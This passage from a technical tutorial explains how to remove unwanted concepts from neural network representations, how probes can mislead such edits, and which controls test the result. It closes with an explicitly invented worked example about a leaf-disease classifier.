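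Another experiment by Xie and colleagues supports this explanation. They removed cassette players and chainsaws together at layer 18, which the search had selected for both. Each concept had its own autoencoder, trained for that layer. Consistency across eight other kinds of object averaged 21.84, compared with 24.62 in the unedited model, and image quality did not fall. Two edits can therefore coexist when the layer suits both, although this test did not measure how well the two concepts were removed.

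The single-layer result is also uncertain, because the paper's sweep of layers gave 32.9 per cent for layer 18 alone. Compared with that figure, all the two-layer edits would appear better at suppressing nudity, but not at following the prompt. A fair test would train a second autoencoder on representations that already include the first edit, then compare one and two layers over several runs.

Klochkov and colleagues avoid outdated fits by refitting their probes throughout training. The layers also learn to do the task under all the penalties at once, whereas an edited model stays frozen and receives unfamiliar representations at each edited layer.

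The two studies also define success differently. Removing a false cue such as stripes could raise accuracy on plain digits, but removing nudity that the prompts asked for was bound to reduce consistency. The networks differ too, since M7 is a simple chain and CLEAR edits a transformer with a residual stream. None of these studies compares training with editing in the same network, so it is unknown how much each difference matters.

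### Choosing how many layers to treat

Editing one layer is enough when nothing after it can rebuild the concept, as when a linear classifier takes the erased last-layer representation directly as input. One layer is also the better starting point for a method that deletes dozens of directions, or for an edit like CLEAR's whose features fit only one layer.

Editing several layers makes sense when nonlinear layers or unedited routes follow the first edit. Edits are best added one at a time. After the first edit, new probes fitted at the later layers test whether the concept has returned. If it has, the next step is to fit an eraser at the first layer where it is readable again, using the edited network's representations, and then repeat the check. A concept that returns but doesn't affect the output may not justify another edit, unless the aim is to keep anyone from reading it.

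Training penalties can apply to both an early layer and the last one from the start, as in M7. Editing a single layer of a frozen model can underestimate how much the model relies on a concept, because later layers may recover it. Scrubbing the concept from every layer can overestimate that reliance, because the damage accumulates. Running both tests is more informative than running either alone.

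## Checking what was removed and what it cost

A probe at chance is weak evidence that a removal worked. Replacing every representation with zeros would put any probe at chance and leave the network with no information for its task.

When the concept and the task label are correlated, chance-level accuracy in predicting the concept can mean that the edit also damaged information the task needs. In the earlier biographies, profession predicts gender, so if no probe of any kind can predict gender with more than 50 per cent accuracy, the edit must have damaged the information about profession too.

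### How a probe picks up the task

The probe can also cause damage when it supplies the direction to delete. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove this under conditions that should make the probe's job easy:

1. The layer stores the concept and the task in separate numbers, and its representations are fixed.
2. The concept's own numbers are enough for a linear probe to recognise the concept perfectly.
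3. The concept and the task are correlated. Specifically, among the examples nearest to that ideal probe's boundary, the task's numbers also separate the two values of the concept.
4. Training finds the probe with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Probes fitted with the usual logistic loss approach this one if they train for long enough on separable data.

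The probe therefore gives some weight to the task's numbers, although this doesn't make it more accurate. Tilting the boundary towards them moves it further from the nearest examples, and the other examples are far enough away to lose some distance.

Suppose a layer stores profession in y and gender in a. Most people are either male professors at (1, 1) or women in other jobs at (−1, −1). The exceptions are men in other jobs at (−1, 3) and female professors at (1, −3). The sign of a always gives the right gender, so a probe that uses only a is perfect, with a margin of 1. The probe y + a is also perfect and has a larger margin, √2 (about 1.41). Training therefore tends to produce this second probe, which weights profession and gender equally.

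Projecting out that probe's direction leaves

((y − a)/2, (a − y)/2).

Male professors and women in other jobs both end up at (0, 0), so no classifier can tell them apart. The other two groups move to (−2, 2) and (2, −2), where a new probe can still detect their gender. Deleting the direction this probe finds sets every representation to zero.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove a general version of this for repeated projection. The first step either mixes the task's features with the concept's or damages the task's features alone. Each later step that finds a new direction shortens the representations, so enough steps can delete everything that correlates with the concept.

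Adversarial training has a related weakness. The adversary can be exactly as accurate against an encoder that still uses the concept as against one that doesn't, even when the encoder that uses it has a wider margin on the task. Under further assumptions about the hardest examples, training favors the encoder that uses the concept. These proofs cover only linear layers on top of a fixed representation, so the experiments are better evidence about real networks.

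### Removing a concept that the classifier never used

The experiments used RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on three tasks: detecting contradictions between sentences, mentions of other users in tweets, and the sentiment of tweets. The concepts to remove were, respectively, negation words, the author's gender and the author's race. A fourth, artificial task was to spot number words, with sentence length as the concept. The researchers made several versions of each dataset, varying how often the concept agreed with the task label.

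They began with what they call a clean classifier, trained only on examples with one value of the concept, such as sentences without negation. Using the concept would not have helped it classify these examples, so removing the concept should not have affected its accuracy.

Repeated projection reduced the clean classifier to guessing on the contradiction task at every level of correlation above zero. On both tweet tasks, accuracy fell below 60 per cent. Accuracy did not collapse on these three tasks when there was no correlation. On the artificial task, accuracy eventually fell to 50 per cent even without correlation, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

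Retraining the final layer after each projection reduced the damage. But when the concept agreed with the label in over 80 per cent of examples, accuracy still fell by more than 20 per cent on all three datasets shown.

A common precaution is to stop projecting as soon as task accuracy drops. On the artificial task with 80 per cent agreement, the resulting classifier used the concept more than before. Changing only a sentence's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, or about 10 if the final layer was retrained.

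Adversarial training reduced the contradiction classifier's reliance on negation but did not eliminate it. On the tweets, it made no significant difference. When it started from a clean classifier, it taught the classifier to use the concept.

These results also undermine amnesic probing as Elazar and colleagues first did it, with repeated projection. Removing a concept this way lowered the accuracy of a classifier that never used it, so a drop in accuracy does not prove that a classifier relies on the concept.

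### Which later methods answer the objection

Kumar, Tan and Sharma conjecture that any removal method based on a probe will fail in similar ways. The simplest remedy is to fit the probe on a balanced concept dataset, which removes the correlation their argument depends on. Their results without correlation support this, but those on the artificial task show that unlimited projection can still be unsafe with balanced data.

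LEACE works in one step, so it can't erase the whole representation through repeated removals, but it still removes part of the task signal when the concept and the task are correlated in the examples. SPLINCE protects that signal but needs task labels, and Holstege and colleagues report that it sometimes fails in middle layers.

*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method that fits a concept probe and a task probe together and forces their directions to be perpendicular. It then uses statistical tests to assign each direction to the concept or the task. This works well if the layer stores the concept and the task at right angles. In an entangled layer it can remove only the part of the concept that is perpendicular to the task, and it does not guarantee linear erasure.

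*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* uses no probe. It trains an encoder to produce the edited representation and a decoder to rebuild the original from that representation and the concept label. A penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the edited representation and the concept. The encoder has to keep whatever information the label doesn't supply, which should include the information needed for the task. On BERT's representations of biographies, a new classifier could predict gender with about 56 per cent accuracy, roughly chance, while accuracy on profession was about 74 per cent. At a similar level of erasure, Obliviator reached only about 61 per cent on profession, even though it used profession labels. The method's guarantee assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept, so it doesn't cover tasks correlated with the concept.

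Every method tested in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) had a trade-off between removing a concept completely and leaving other information alone. Nonlinear methods were more reliable than linear ones in early and middle layers, but not in later ones. Anyone removing a concept still needs to check the result, whichever method and layer they choose.

### Fresh probes, linear and nonlinear

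The probe that guided the removal cannot show whether the concept is gone, because the edit was designed to make that probe fail. Testing the removal requires new probes, fitted to the edited representations and scored on examples that were not used to fit either the eraser or the probes. The concept should be balanced across the task labels in these examples, so that the probes cannot predict it from an intact task feature.

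A linear probe shows whether linear erasure worked, and a small nonlinear network can detect information about the concept that remains. *MANCE* made this comparison for 13 language models and three concepts, using a network with 128 hidden units. After linear erasure with LEACE, the network beat the best constant guess by 18.6 percentage points on average, and it was at chance in only 5 of the 39 model-concept pairs.

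"At chance" needs a margin of error. With 2,400 test examples, as in that study, an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of about one point. The study counted a result as chance only if it was within half a point, so some results could have passed or failed by luck. Accuracy well below chance is also a sign that information survives, because reversing the probe's answers would make most of them right.

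A low score from the nonlinear probe may only mean that little information of any kind is left. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the concept became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions.

### Random edits and clean classifiers

Deleting random directions at the same layer shows how much harm an edit of that size does regardless of the concept. The random edit should produce the same average squared change in the representations as the concept edit, as in the tests on BERT in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*. Deleting the same number of directions is not enough, because representations often vary more along a concept direction than along a random one, so deleting the concept direction changes them more. Repeating the random edit with different directions shows how much the loss varies by chance.

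The random-direction control misses the failure that Kumar, Tan and Sharma describe. A random direction in a wide layer hardly overlaps with the task, whereas a badly estimated concept direction may overlap with it a great deal. A clean classifier, trained on examples with a single value of the concept, can test for this failure. Any accuracy it loses under the same removal procedure is damage to the task.

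### Accuracy before and after retraining

To find out why an edit lowered task accuracy, we can measure accuracy with the later layers frozen and again after retraining them. If retraining restores accuracy, the information was still there but the later layers couldn't use it correctly. If accuracy stays low, the edit probably deleted something the task needs.

The retraining examples should be balanced, or the later layers may learn to use any traces of the concept that remain. But retraining on balanced examples can improve a network even when nothing has been removed, so a fair comparison requires retraining the unedited network on the same examples.

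### Data where the concept is no help

Accuracy on data like the training set can stay high because the network still uses the concept. Accuracy on examples without the concept, such as digits without stripes, helps show whether the network can do the task without it. But a network may also do badly on plain digits just because it has never seen any, so examples that reverse the usual link, such as a digit with another digit's stripes, are also useful. They show whether the concept can still mislead the network.

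Where it is possible to change only the concept in an input, the change in the network's answer measures reliance directly. For most photographs and texts this is difficult, and worst-group accuracy is the practical substitute. Kumar, Tan and Sharma turn it into a score by comparing a classifier f with a clean one on the examples that break the correlation:

score = |1 − (accuracy of f) / (accuracy of the clean classifier)|.

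If f gets 60 per cent of these examples right and the clean classifier gets 80 per cent, the score is 0.25. On the artificial task, where reliance could also be measured directly, the correlation between the two measures was 0.83 at one level of label noise and 0.95 at another. The score doesn't show which classifier is more accurate, since f would also score 0.25 if it got every example right, so both accuracies are worth reporting.

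The size of the smallest group also limits precision. If that group has 50 examples and the true accuracy is 80 per cent, the measured accuracy can easily be 11 points too high or too low.

### Concepts that should survive

The edit may leave the main task unharmed but destroy something else that people need from the representation. New probes for a few other concepts, fitted before and after the removal, can detect this, but testing only concepts unrelated to the target will understate the damage. When *MANCE* removed each of 40 attributes from representations of faces, the best version of its method kept the average loss on the five attributes least correlated with the target within three points in all 40 cases. For the five most correlated attributes, it did so in 34 cases. The attribute most correlated with "male", for example, was wearing lipstick.

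An edit can also strengthen a concept it was meant to leave alone. Holstege and colleagues removed gender stereotypes about professions from the last layer of the language model Llama 2 7B and tried to keep factual gender, as in "waitress". They measured how much each kind of information changed the odds that the model would write "he" rather than "she".

| Edit | Stereotype: change in odds | Factual gender: change in odds |
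|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 times | 15.71 times |
| LEACE | 0.85 times | 12.14 times |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 times | 24.27 times |

A factor of one would mean no effect. Both edits pushed the factor for stereotypes slightly past one, and SPLINCE made the model respond more strongly to factual gender than before. Whether this side effect is a benefit depends on the application, but a test that measures only losses would miss it.

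### Symptoms and remedies

The table lists common patterns in these checks. Each has other possible explanations, so the remedies are things to try first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy is far above accuracy without the concept | The network still relies on the concept, perhaps through another layer or route | Probe the later layers and treat the first one where the concept returns; in training, penalise an early layer and the last one |
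| Training accuracy and accuracy without the concept fall together | The removal deletes information that the task needs | Balance the concept dataset, delete fewer directions or try another layer |
| Accuracy falls with later layers frozen but recovers after retraining | The later layers misread the edited representation | Keep the retrained layers, or use a smaller edit |
| A linear probe is at chance but a nonlinear one is not | The removal achieved only linear erasure | Accept this if a linear classifier comes next; otherwise use a nonlinear method |
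| Random edits of equal size do as much harm | The edit is too large for the layer | Delete fewer directions or reduce the strength |
| A clean classifier loses accuracy | The concept direction overlaps with the task | Estimate it again on balanced examples, then compare layers |
| Average accuracy holds but worst-group accuracy falls | The edit has mixed the concept with the task | Avoid repeated projection and check each group separately |
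| The training penalty shrinks but a new probe still finds the concept | The network has rescaled the concept or copied it into many numbers | Fix the layer's scale and judge removal by the probe's accuracy |

Klochkov and colleagues' residual network showed the pattern in the first row when they penalised only layers that do not precede a contraction.

### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. A small convolutional network classifies leaves as diseased or healthy from 32 by 32 pixel grey photographs. In the training data, 90 per cent of the diseased leaves and 10 per cent of the healthy ones lie next to a ruler. The aim is to stop the network from using the ruler.

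| Stage | Grid | Channels | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 32 × 32 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Layer 1 | 16 × 16 | 32 | 8,192 |
| Layer 2 | 16 × 16 | 48 | 12,288 |
| Layer 3 | 8 × 8 | 64 | 4,096 |
| Layer 4 | 4 × 4 | 32 | 512 |

A linear classifier takes layer 4 as input. The concept could be removed at layer 2, which is the widest, at layer 3, which comes just before an eightfold contraction, or at layer 4, after which nothing can rebuild it. The concept dataset has 500 photographs of each combination of leaf and ruler, and a separate test set has 1,000 of each.

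The owner of the network fits a LEACE eraser at each candidate layer in turn and leaves everything else frozen. The second column of the table weights the four combinations in the same proportions as in the training data. The last column gives the accuracy of a nonlinear probe at layer 4 for the ruler.

| Layer edited | Accuracy, rulers as in training | Accuracy, no rulers | Worst group | Probe for ruler |
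|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% | 62% | 97% |
| Layer 2 | 95% | 82% | 66% | 91% |
| Layer 3 | 92% | 90% | 86% | 58% |
| Layer 4 | 77% | 74% | 70% | 54% |

The edit at layer 2 achieves little because layers 3 and 4 rebuild the concept. Accuracy with rulers stays far above accuracy without them, as in the first row of the symptoms table. With the edit at layer 4, both accuracies fall, so the edit seems to delete part of the disease signal.

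Removing the concept at layer 3 also lowers accuracy by three points when rulers appear as in training, mostly because the network can no longer use them as a shortcut. Without rulers, accuracy rises by ten points.

In the first control, random edits of equal size lower the score by at most one point at any of the three layers, so layer 4 isn't fragile in general. The second control is a clean network with the same widths, trained only on photographs without rulers. It scores 92 per cent on such photographs, and the same procedure doesn't lower that score at layer 2, but lowers it by one point at layer 3 and two at layer 4. The narrowness of layer 4 therefore can't account for most of the damage there in the original network. More likely, training on photographs in which rulers and disease were correlated made that network merge the two in layer 4.

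Next, the owner retrains the final classifier on the concept dataset, using disease labels, and measures worst-group accuracy again. The last column shows the result of a probe for the leaf's species, which other users of the network need.

| Layer edited | Worst group after retraining | Probe for species |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 93% |
| Layer 2 | 82% | 93% |
| Layer 3 | 88% | 92% |
| Layer 4 | 73% | 85% |

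Retraining alone raises worst-group accuracy from 62 to 81 per cent, so most of the improvement doesn't require removing the concept. Editing layer 3 adds another seven points. This gain is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 1,000 photographs per group its standard error is about 1.6 points. At layer 4, retraining recovers only three points, which confirms that most of the lost information is gone.

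The owner chooses layer 3 and keeps the retrained classifier. Adding an edit at layer 4 would hide the last traces of the ruler, but it would risk the damage seen there and isn't needed to stop the shortcut. If the aim had been to make the ruler undetectable, 58 per cent would be too high, and the next step would be to try a nonlinear method at layer 3. Because the test photographs helped to choose the layer, the final accuracy figures should come from a new set.
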